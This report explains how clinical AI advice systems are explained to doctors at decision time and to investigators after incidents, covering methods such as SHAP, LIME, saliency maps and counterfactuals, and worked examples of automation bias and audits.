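# Explaining clinical AI at the time of a decision and after an incident

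## Algorithmic advice in clinical care and the methods used to explain it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, while the clinician makes the final decision. The earliest systems, from the late 1950s, followed rules that people had written. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program fits a model to the records of many past patients, and the model then uses a new patient's data to estimate a risk, suggest a diagnosis or recommend a dose. In the usual arrangement, as described in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), the model draws on the electronic health record, including test results, diagnoses, notes and images, and a screen shows the clinician the patient's data with alerts and recommendations, sometimes with an explanation.

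In this setting, an explanation is information about why the model produced a given output. Explanations are in demand because doctors are responsible for what happens to the patient but may be unable to follow the software's calculation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual hope that doctors can use the reasons behind a suggestion to "debug" it and decide whether to follow it in a particular case. An investigator may want the same information weeks later, after something has gone wrong.

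### Four current examples

The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score rises above a chosen threshold. Epic Systems, the records company that makes the model, counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. With the threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site, so staff still have to work out whether each alert is real.

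Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes how software was used in the Swedish MASAI trial. The software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, used the score to assign the scan to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings on the image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Among nearly 106,000 women, screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms.

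A dosing recommender proposes the treatment itself. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested one in a trial at three Shanghai hospitals. The software used each diabetic patient's glucose measurements and current insulin regimen to calculate doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians reviewed on their morning rounds. With the software, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, about the same as patients whose doses senior specialists chose (73.6%).

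The newest clinical advice systems use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write their answers word by word. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied one such system, AI Consult, at 16 clinics in Kenya. It runs inside the medical record and comments automatically while the clinician documents the visit. The clinician can accept, modify or disregard each comment.

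### Why many models cannot be read directly

According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first of the Epic model's two versions was a regression with fixed coefficients. A regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Anyone who has the coefficients can redo the sum by hand and see what heart rate or age contributed.

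The second version is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. A training program builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the score combines all their outputs. A single tree is easy to read, but a large collection is hard to follow because the same input appears in many trees, with different cut-offs and alongside different inputs. Deep neural networks, which dominate image reading and underlie language models, are even harder to interpret because they can have millions of parameters, and a single parameter need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. A hospital may also be unable to inspect even a simple formula if the company that makes the model keeps it proprietary.

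The second Epic model, which is less readable than the first, outperformed it at all four sites that Wong and colleagues examined. But its developers had also changed the data and the definition of sepsis and tuned the model to each hospital, so the improvement can't be attributed to complexity alone. An intensive care review, *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, says that the performance gap between readable and complex models is often minimal on structured clinical data.

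### How the main kinds of explanation work

The simplest option is to use an inherently interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. Regressions, short decision trees, points-based scores and rule lists are all of this kind. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a heart disease rule that adds 1.2 to the risk if the patient is over 60, has a certain type of chest pain and shows a certain pattern on the electrocardiogram. But a patient can trigger several overlapping rules, some raising the risk and others lowering it, which makes the total harder to interpret.

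Post-hoc methods are used for all other models, and explain a trained model from outside. "Post-hoc" here means after the model is trained, so a doctor can see the explanation before deciding, or an investigator can see it afterwards. Over 80% of the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed used post-hoc methods.

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it raised or lowered a particular output. Software can compute these scores by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. In a neural network, it can also work backwards through the calculation to find how much a tiny change in each input would change the output.

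The best-known perturbation method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's actual values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of each change can depend on the order in which the values are added, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders. For example, an invented sepsis score might have two inputs, lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and blood pressure, and be applied to a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure.

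| Patient values supplied to the model | Predicted sepsis risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (average patient) | 4% |
| Lactate only | 10% |
| Blood pressure only | 8% |
| Both | 20% |

Lactate adds 6 percentage points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its score is the average, +9. Blood pressure adds 4 or 10, so its score is +7. The parts sum exactly to the prediction: 4 + 9 + 7 = 20. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so practical software uses shortcuts. The scores describe the model, not the patient's body, so a +9 for lactate does not mean that lowering lactate would cut the patient's real risk by nine points.

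LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also scores each input's contribution. It generates many slightly altered versions of the patient, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the real patient. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the same patient and heart disease model. SHAP gave chest pain type the largest risk-lowering score, −0.15, while LIME gave the patient's chest pain category only −0.02 and attributed most of the reduction to the absence of angina during exercise. The two methods can disagree because they define a contribution differently.

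For images, attribution produces a saliency map, a heat map over the scan that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a common technique, calculates how strongly each pattern detected by a late layer of the neural network affects the diagnosis. It then adds up the patterns, weighted by their effect, and lays the sum over the image. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* recounts a case in which such maps, together with artificially altered images, revealed that some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on irrelevant features such as the letter "R" printed beside the patient's right side.

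Another approach is to show the doctor past cases. Software can find earlier patients whose data most resemble the current patient's, or estimate which patients in the training data most influenced the output. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used the second method in a simulated intensive care unit, where the screen showed the three most influential training cases beside a recommended dose. The doctor can then judge whether those patients are a fair comparison.

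A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the invented sepsis score triggers an alert at 15%. The explanation might be that if the lactate had been 2.8 instead of 4.0, the risk would have been 14% and there would have been no alert. Software finds the explanation by testing altered versions of the patient's data and keeping the one closest to the original that changes the output. The software's designers have to define "closest" and rule out useless answers, such as that a younger patient would not have triggered the alert.

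Some dosing advisers allow a related comparison. Developers often build them by reinforcement learning, in which a program uses past treatment records to estimate how well each possible dose is likely to turn out. The screen can then show whether the estimate for the recommended dose was much better than those for the alternatives or only slightly better. Festor and colleagues included a comparison of this type, written in words.

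A language model can explain its advice by writing out its reasons, and this is the easiest kind of explanation to read. The model generates the rationale the same way it generates the recommendation, one word at a time, and no separate procedure measures which facts in the record drove the advice. A fluent rationale may therefore be low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

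### Local and global explanations

Most of the examples so far are local explanations, which account for one output for one patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. One way to get one is to collect local scores for thousands of patients and look for patterns. Another is the partial dependence plot. Software sets one input to the same value for every patient in a dataset, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this across a range of values. Padmanabhan and colleagues plotted this for a change on the exercise electrocardiogram that signals poor blood supply to the heart. Predicted risk rose gradually while the change was small, rose steeply beyond 2 millimetres, and levelled off above 3 millimetres.

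Global explanations are good for finding patterns that a model should not rely on. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a program for predicting deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The association was real in the training data, but it would mislead in a hospital where priests visit for other reasons. Because global explanations average over patients, they can miss an input that hardly matters across a whole population but decides the output for a small group with an unusual condition. Only a local explanation will show that input's effect.

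### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. Rejecting good advice because a machine produced it can also harm patients. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Much of the literature uses the term "appropriate trust" instead, including *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025). But trust is an attitude, and a doctor can report high trust on a questionnaire and still overrule the software when treating a patient.

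To judge whether doctors rely on advice appropriately, someone has to check the advice as well as how often doctors follow it. Physicians in the Shanghai insulin trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. That may have been sensible, given how well the patients did, but it would have been alarming if the recommended doses had been poor. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 AI Consult outputs that carried the most serious grade of alert. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe to some degree. But clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, and the experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The more common mistake there was probably failing to follow sound advice.

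Clinicians cannot solve the problem by always accepting or always refusing algorithmic advice, because its quality varies from patient to patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations for supporting the circulation in 6,928 sepsis patients. Overall, the recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions, but in complex cases they were significantly worse.

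### The running example

This report will return to one complex case, adapted from a scenario that Festor and colleagues staged with a mannequin and invented AI advice. A patient in intensive care has sepsis from an infected, leaking heart valve. The patient's blood pressure is already raised, but an AI dosing adviser recommends a steep increase in vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

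More vasopressor would be reasonable for many septic patients, whose blood pressure has dropped dangerously low. This patient's pressure is not low, and tighter vessels make the heart pump against more resistance, which can push more blood back through the leaking valve. The recommendation is an aberrant suggestion, an output that departs from what the patient's condition or accepted practice would support. What could the doctor have been shown before choosing the dose? If the doctor followed the advice and the patient was harmed, what could an investigator later find out about why the software gave it?

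## Three times at which an explanation can be given

The doctor choosing the vasopressor dose and the investigator reviewing that decision weeks later may both want to know why the software recommended a steep increase. The doctor can still choose a different dose, but the investigator can only help prevent future mistakes. Other people need explanations even earlier, when they are deciding whether a hospital should use the software.

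### Who needs an explanation, and when

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) divides explanations by whether people receive them before, during or after a task. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division around the model's prediction, using "prediction" to mean any output, including a recommended dose. A prior explanation comes before the prediction, a contemporaneous explanation at the same time, and a post explanation afterwards.

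They then matched each group of people who might want an explanation to a time and a purpose. These are the groups that matter most in clinical care:

| Who wants the explanation | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving the system | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance |
| Company or other body putting the system into service | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance, continuous improvement |
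| Expert user, such as a clinician | Same time as the decision | Confidence, consent and control, challenge |
| Person the prediction is about, such as a patient | Same time as the decision | Challenge |
| Accident investigator | After the incident | Clarity, compliance, continuous improvement |

"Confidence" means judging whether the system, or one of its outputs, is good enough to act on. "Consent and control" means keeping the choice with people, and "challenge" means contesting an output. McDermid and colleagues drew these purposes from their own work with developers, companies and regulators, and they call for further studies to confirm them. The table also simplifies some of the times. A patient might challenge a decision on the spot or through a lawyer a year later, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that legal processes may need explanations after the event.

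They also suggested techniques for each group. They listed counterfactual explanations under both the clinician and the accident investigator, so the technique alone does not indicate when someone used it.

### Before use: two networks for ventilator weaning

Weaning means taking a patient off a breathing machine. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. McDermid and colleagues described two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready for weaning in the next hour. The developers trained both on the records of 1,839 admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database, and tested them on 231 others.

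The first model, a convolutional network (a design best known from image recognition), was right 86.5% of the time, and the second, an ordinary deep network, 87.1%. A regulator with only those figures would have little reason to prefer either.

The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method for neural networks. It compares each unit's response to a patient's data with its response to a reference input, and converts the differences into a score for each input feature. Both networks relied heavily on how alert the patient was. The deep network also gave noticeable weight to age and gender. The convolutional network gave almost none to either, or to ethnicity, and relied more on things clinicians normally consider, such as breath depth and the ventilator's mode.

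The scores gave regulators a specific difference to ask about before either network was used to advise on a real patient. They don't prove that the convolutional network is fairer or that the deep network was wrong to use age. McDermid and colleagues point out that making a model formally blind to a characteristic such as gender rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, used the weaning problem to work out what explanations can contribute to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They first compared candidate models by how well each separated patients who were ready for weaning from those who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The convolutional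 network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network for its performance, so they needed post-hoc methods to explain it.

They used explanations at three points in the argument:

- **Choosing the training data.** Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to include patients whose weaning had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and randomly picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network that had learned from the failures wrongly predicted that this patient was ready. The researchers then estimated how much each training case had helped or harmed that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed weanings, and they left the whole group out.
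- **Checking the model against medical knowledge.** They averaged DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset. The five most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. These fitted the clinical evidence, including a published weaning checklist.
- **Testing robustness.** For a 78-year-old woman whom the network expected to stay on the ventilator, they searched for small changes that would reverse the prediction. At least five of the 25 inputs had to change, so a single faulty reading probably would not have reversed it.

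The evidence is uneven. One test patient is weak grounds for excluding a group from the training data, though there was also a medical reason to suspect those cases, because weaning too early may have caused some of the failures. The robustness result comes from one patient too, and Jia and colleagues say that many more would be needed. The ranking of inputs covers the whole dataset, but it shows only what the model relies on, and clinicians have to judge whether the model is right to do so.

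Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own. The weaning network would probably still need clinical trials, and its developers would have to produce new explanations whenever they updated it. Even thorough work before deployment covers only general behaviour and the test patients someone thought to examine. If none of those patients had both a leaking heart valve and raised blood pressure, nobody would have seen how the dosing adviser handled that combination.

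### Defining run-time and post-incident explanations

Once the software is in use, "contemporaneous" becomes ambiguous. McDermid and colleagues define their three times relative to the prediction, but their table refers to deployment, the decision and the incident. A post-hoc method can normally explain a prediction only after the software has made it, so an explanation that appears one second later is late relative to the prediction but early relative to the decision of a doctor who thinks for ten minutes.

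*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the time of an explanation, t<sub>E</sub>, with the time of the event it explains, t<sub>X</sub>. The explanation comes before the event if t<sub>E</sub> < t<sub>X</sub>, during it if the two are equal, and after it if t<sub>E</sub> > t<sub>X</sub>. But if the event is the software's suggestion, the doctor's explanation and the investigator's both count as "after". To separate them, the definition also needs the time t<sub>D</sub> when the clinician commits to a decision, for instance by signing the order.

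A **run-time explanation** is information about why the algorithm made a suggestion, available to the clinician in the normal workflow before they commit to a decision (t<sub>X</sub> ≤ t<sub>E</sub> < t<sub>D</sub>). *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a system, which began running at Zhongshan Hospital in China in December 2022. Its interface shows an insulin dose and an explanation for it in real time.

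A **post-incident explanation** is an account of a past suggestion, produced after an error, harm or near miss to investigate what happened. The definition depends on purpose as well as time. If a patient recovers without trouble and asks a month later why the software suggested a certain drug, the answer is neither a run-time nor a post-incident explanation.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report by the European regulation research centre CERRE, distinguishes four settings for explaining an individual output. Data scientists need explanations during design and testing, and a human decision-maker needs one before acting on an output. A person supervising an automatic process needs to know what it is doing while it runs. Afterwards, an auditor or an affected person, such as a patient, may want an explanation to challenge a decision. The last setting covers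 more than post-incident explanation, because someone can challenge a decision that involved no error or harm.

### What "post-hoc" means

"Post-hoc" is Latin for "after this", but writers disagree about what a post-hoc explanation comes after. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), people apply post-hoc methods after training the model. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), post-hoc explanations come after the model has made a decision. *XABPs* (2025), on automated business processes, distinguishes "run-time" explanations from "post-hoc" ones, which come after the process has finished and serve purposes such as auditing and debugging. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the term to describe an explanation's source. Its "post-hoc rationalisation" comes from outside the decision process, possibly from an observer who sees only the system's behaviour,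 while an "introspective" explanation draws on the process itself.

Even closely related papers use "post-hoc" differently. McDermid and colleagues write of giving investigators explanations "post-hoc", meaning after the event. Jia and colleagues, who include three of those four researchers, use the term for methods such as DeepLIFT, no matter when someone applies them.

The confusion can badly mislead a reader of the medical literature. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed how users evaluate explanations in healthcare and found post-hoc methods in 51 of the papers, more than any other type. "Post-hoc" here refers to the technique, but a reader who took it to mean "after an incident" would conclude that researchers mostly study investigations.

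It is safer to ask separately how an explanation was produced and when it was used. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example of a post-hoc method used at run-time. The other three examples below are invented.

| | Run-time | Post-incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable model** | A points-based sepsis score lists the points for each of the patient's test results while the doctor decides whether to start antibiotics. | After a missed case of sepsis, an investigator adds up the points again and finds that someone had entered the lactate result wrongly. |
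| **Post-hoc method** | Intensive care doctors see which inputs mattered most to a recommended dose before they prescribe, as in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. | After the vasopressor harms the patient with the leaking valve, an investigator runs SHAP on the stored data to see which inputs raised the recommended dose. |

The two rows are less sharply separated than the columns. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree too large for anyone to take in. The tree is still transparent, since anyone can inspect every branch, but a doctor would need software to find the short rule that applies to one patient. That software works after training, yet the rule it extracts is exactly the one the model used. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that post-hoc methods often work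 on interpretable models, and that these methods are useful in legal proceedings because people can apply them retroactively.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the dosing adviser calculates SHAP scores with every recommendation but stores them on a server that doctors cannot access. The scores are not a run-time explanation, because the doctor cannot see them before choosing the dose. They are not yet a post-incident explanation either, because nobody is investigating an incident. If an investigator later uses them, they become evidence for such an explanation.

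*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) recommends keeping a log of actions and explanations for people who need them after the fact. Such a log can be valuable because, if the developer has updated the model since the incident, running the new version on the old data may give different scores. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a system that would show the clinician a brief explanation at the point of care and keep the model version and the rationale in the patient's record for later audit.

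An explanation behind a button beside the recommended dose is a run-time explanation even if nobody presses the button, because the definition requires only that it be available. It would not be a run-time explanation if opening it meant logging in to a separate system that doctors never use on a ward round, since that is not part of the normal workflow. A trial that compared wards with and without the button would measure the effect of offering an explanation, much as a drug trial may count everyone assigned to a tablet, including those who never swallow it. To measure the effect of reading the explanation, researchers would also have to record who opened it.

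Timing is harder to judge when a treatment involves a series of decisions, because an explanation has to be classified separately for each one. Suppose a doctor raises the vasopressor at noon without looking at the explanation, reads it at one o'clock, and then has to set the next dose. The explanation was available for the noon decision but unread, as in the button example. If the software had instead displayed it only at one o'clock, it would have come too late to be a run-time explanation for the noon dose, but it could still be one for the next.

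An hour-old explanation may also be out of date, because it describes a recommendation based on the noon readings. In a long treatment, the run-time and post-incident categories can overlap. If the doctor requested the explanation because the patient suddenly got worse after the noon dose, it is a post-incident explanation of the first recommendation and a run-time explanation for the next decision.

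Finally, a nurse notices that the patient's blood pressure is already high and stops the order before any extra drug is given. The unit reviews the recommendation that afternoon. Although no harm occurred, the review produces a post-incident explanation, because the doctor had already committed to the dose and the purpose is to investigate a near miss. If the doctor had read an explanation before signing, spotted the problem and rejected the advice, that explanation would have been a run-time one. An explanation from a later review of the rejected recommendation would still be post-incident.

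### How the two kinds differ

| | Run-time explanation | Post-incident explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | The clinician treating the patient | Investigators, the hospital and the developer, and sometimes regulators or courts |
| **Question** | Should I follow this suggestion for this patient? | Why did the software suggest this, and could it happen again? |
| **Time available** | Often seconds or minutes | Often days or longer |
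| **Evidence** | The patient in front of the clinician and the data so far | Stored data, comparable cases and usually the outcome |
| **Standard of success** | The clinician accepts sound advice and rejects unsound advice | The investigator correctly identifies what produced the suggestion and what needs to change |

Regulators recognise both purposes. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, recommends providing information about a model's logic, where available, to help people assess an output while making care decisions. It also lists detecting and investigating errors among the benefits of transparency.

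One explanation will rarely serve both audiences equally well. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors spent about 80 seconds on each simulated case, including choosing doses of two drugs. A doctor working at that speed might be able to use a list of the three most important inputs, but not a report on the training data. Explanations also take time to produce. McDermid and colleagues' DeepLIFT charts took one to two minutes each on a modest computer. That delay would hardly matter to an investigator, but many of the doctors in the experiment would have finished the case before the chart was ready.

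Investigators and clinicians can each have evidence the other lacks. Investigators usually know what happened to the patient, which the clinician could not know when making the decision. But the clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and use information that never entered the model, such as a biopsy result. Much of that may be missing from the record investigators later read. In a near miss, investigators also don't learn what the aberrant dose would have done.

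Knowing the outcome can also distort the investigator's judgement. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) notes that a decision can turn out well even if the explanation for it was inappropriate, or badly even if the explanation justified it. If the patient with the leaking valve had survived the extra vasopressor unharmed, the recommendation would still have been aberrant, and the reasons for it would still have needed attention. Likewise, a patient doing badly does not by itself show that the recommendation was unsound.

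The standards of success differ because clinicians and investigators use explanations differently. A clinician needs enough information to make a good choice about one patient, and an incomplete explanation may provide it. Suppose the screen lists low urine output as the main reason for the vasopressor increase, when the model was responding mainly to a high lactate. The doctor may see that low urine output does not justify the dose and reject it, so the wrong explanation happens to lead to a safe decision. If an investigator relies on the same explanation, the hospital might correct how it records urine output and leave the real fault in place. Faithfulness matters at both times, but a post-incident explanation fails at its main task without it.

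Even a faithful account of the model gives an investigator only part of what they need. McDermid and colleagues stress that technical methods can identify which inputs influenced the model's output but cannot justify a decision to rely on those inputs. For that justification, the investigator has to ask the people who selected the training data, accepted the model's errors and approved its use.

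## The argument that only an explanation given in time can shape the decision

A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs an explanation of that particular prediction while she is deciding, according to McDermid and colleagues. A short argument about timing supports them:

1. A clinician's decision can depend only on what she knows, believes or expects when she commits to it.
2. A post-incident explanation of a suggestion does not exist until after she has committed to a decision about it.
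3. A post-incident explanation therefore cannot alter that decision.

The first premise holds because nobody can act on information that does not exist yet, and the second follows from the definition of a post-incident explanation. Courts may reason similarly. McCradden and Stedman (2024) write in *Explaining decisions without explainability?* that a court might expect a clinician to have considered anything she could reasonably have known at the time. A doctor who prescribed in January could not have known what an investigator worked out in March.

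The conclusion is only that an explanation given after a decision cannot influence that decision. Doctors can still be influenced by something other than a run-time explanation. For example, the hospital's doctors might have learned from a global explanation, before the dosing adviser was switched on, that it takes no account of heart valves. The doctor treating the patient with the leaking valve would then have known this when she chose the vasopressor dose, even if the screen gave no reasons.

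### Influence and improvement

An explanation that arrives in time to shape a decision may still have no effect on it, because the doctor may ignore the explanation, or read it and prescribe what she would have prescribed anyway. To find out whether explanations change decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without them. They also have to know which decisions were right to tell whether the explanations improve them.

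In experiments, explanations given alongside an AI system's output have sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. It also cites studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made the human-AI team perform worse. McCradden and Stedman describe an experiment in which wrong recommendations harmed clinicians' judgement most when the software listed the patient features supposedly behind them.

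### A worked example

Suppose an AI dosing adviser makes 100 suggestions and 90 are right. A doctor who accepts them all, as physicians in the Shanghai insulin trial nearly did, gets 90 cases right.

Now suppose the screen adds a run-time explanation to each suggestion, and the explanations lead her to reject some of them. She then chooses the treatment herself and is right 70% of the time. If she rejects 6 of the 10 bad suggestions, she gets 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 more cases right. If she also rejects 9 of the 90 good ones, she gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 cases wrong that she would otherwise have got right. The net gain is 1.5 cases, for a total of 91.5.

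Suppose the explanations still help her catch the same six bad suggestions but lead her to reject 18 good ones instead of 9. She then loses 5.4 cases by rejecting good suggestions and ends up 1.2 cases worse off than if she had accepted everything.

The general formula needs five quantities:

- *N* is the number of suggestions.
- *p* is the share of suggestions that are right.
- *s* is the share of bad suggestions she rejects because of the explanation.
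- *f* is the share of good suggestions she rejects because of it.
- *a* is the chance that her own answer is right when she rejects a suggestion.

**Change in correct decisions = N × [(1 − p) × s × a − p × f × (1 − a)]**

The result is positive when *s*/*f* is greater than [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a*)/*a*]. If 90% of suggestions are right and the doctor is right 70% of the time, that threshold is about 3.9, so the explanations have to make her reject bad suggestions at nearly four times the rate of good ones. In the first version she rejected 60% of the bad suggestions and 10% of the good ones, a ratio of 6. In the second she rejected 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3, which is below the threshold.

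Three of the assumptions matter a lot. One is that she is equally good at every case. The cases the algorithm gets wrong may be hard for her too, and if she gets only half of them right, the gain in the first version shrinks from 1.5 cases to 0.3.

Another assumption is that all mistakes are equally serious. If following a bad dose from the adviser did more than 1.2 times as much harm as one of the doctor's own mistakes, even the second version would reduce total harm.

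The example also starts with a doctor who never rejects anything. Real doctors reject some advice without help. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, they stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. For such a doctor, *s* and *f* are the changes that the explanation makes to her usual rejection rates, and either can be negative. Suppose she normally rejects 5 bad suggestions and 12 good ones, which gives her 89.9 correct decisions. A reassuring explanation might cut this to 4 bad and 3 good, which would give her 91.9 correct decisions even though she would let one more bad suggestion through.

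### What an audit adds

An audit affects the cases that come after it. Suppose the hospital examines the adviser after the first 100 suggestions, finds a fault and has the developer correct it, which halves the rate of bad suggestions. The next 100 then contain 5 bad suggestions instead of 10.

| | Correct decisions in first 100 cases | Correct decisions in next 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything, no audit | 90 | 90 |
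| Run-time explanations (first version), no audit | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Accepts everything, audit after 100 cases | 90 | 95 |
| Run-time explanations and audit | 91.5 | 94.25 |

For a doctor who accepts everything, the audit adds no correct decisions in the first 100 cases and 5 in the next 100. The run-time explanations add 1.5 in each set of 100. In practice, which helps more depends on how many faults the audit finds and how many patients come afterwards.

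The last row shows that the two benefits aren't additive. If the doctor still rejects 60% of bad suggestions and 10% of good ones after the audit, she catches only 3 bad suggestions and rejects 9.5 good ones. The explanations now leave her 0.75 of a case worse off. The threshold for *s*/*f* has risen to about 8.1 because good suggestions are more common, but her ratio is still 6. Someone who improves the model should therefore check whether the old explanations still help.

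### Doctors who expect a review

A doctor who knows that someone may later investigate her decisions might check the advice more carefully now. The table does not account for this, since it is based on the assumption that the audit has no effect until it takes place.

Much of the evidence comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked an automated aid more often and made fewer errors. They also tried making pilots accountable, in airline-type cockpit simulations where the automation sometimes failed, and found no significant effect on performance. Performance seemed to depend on whether the pilots themselves felt accountable. That feeling may make people careful, or it may be more common in people who are already careful.

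Other experiments were more encouraging. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, lists a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) among those in which accountability improved performance, but notes that there is little research. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss, describes another experiment, in which 52 undergraduates used an aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Participants whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among participants the researchers had made accountable.

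Undergraduates using an aid that fails so often are in a very different situation from doctors using one that is right nine times out of ten. Still, suppose the prospect of an audit leads the doctor in the worked example to reject 3 bad suggestions and 3 good ones. She gains 2.1 correct decisions by rejecting the bad suggestions and loses 0.9 by rejecting the good ones, so the prospect of an audit adds 1.2 correct decisions over the first 100 cases, before any audit takes place.

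This is a real benefit, but it comes from expecting a review, which the first premise allows for. If two hospitals promise a review and only one carries it out, doctors at both have the same reason to be careful in the first 100 cases. The expectation may prompt the doctor to check the vasopressor dose, but it gives her no information about the adviser, so she cannot learn from it that the adviser has overlooked the valve.

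The prospect of blame can also lead doctors to rely too much on the software. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) collects arguments from 34 publications, including the argument that doctors might follow an unexplained system dogmatically, as a form of defensive medicine, so that nobody can question them later. A hospital would encourage this if it investigated only the cases in which a doctor overruled the software. Also investigating cases in which doctors followed harmful advice would give them a reason to check the advice they receive.

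### Learning from earlier cases

A doctor can also learn from a case after it is over. If the review of the vasopressor incident shows that the adviser does not account for valve disease, everyone who reads it can watch for the problem in later patients with the condition. The review can shape those later decisions, although it comes too late to change the dose that harmed the first patient. It does not explain the adviser's suggestion for a new patient, so the doctor has to notice that the new patient resembles the first.

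People may not learn this reliably. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that researchers had little success with exposing people to automation failures, training them about automation bias or prompting them to verify advice. Some participants made errors even after opening information that showed the automation was wrong, which suggests they looked at it without taking it in. But seeing a failure is different from learning why it happened. A review that gives doctors a specific warning sign, such as a leaking valve, might work better than a general lesson that software makes mistakes.

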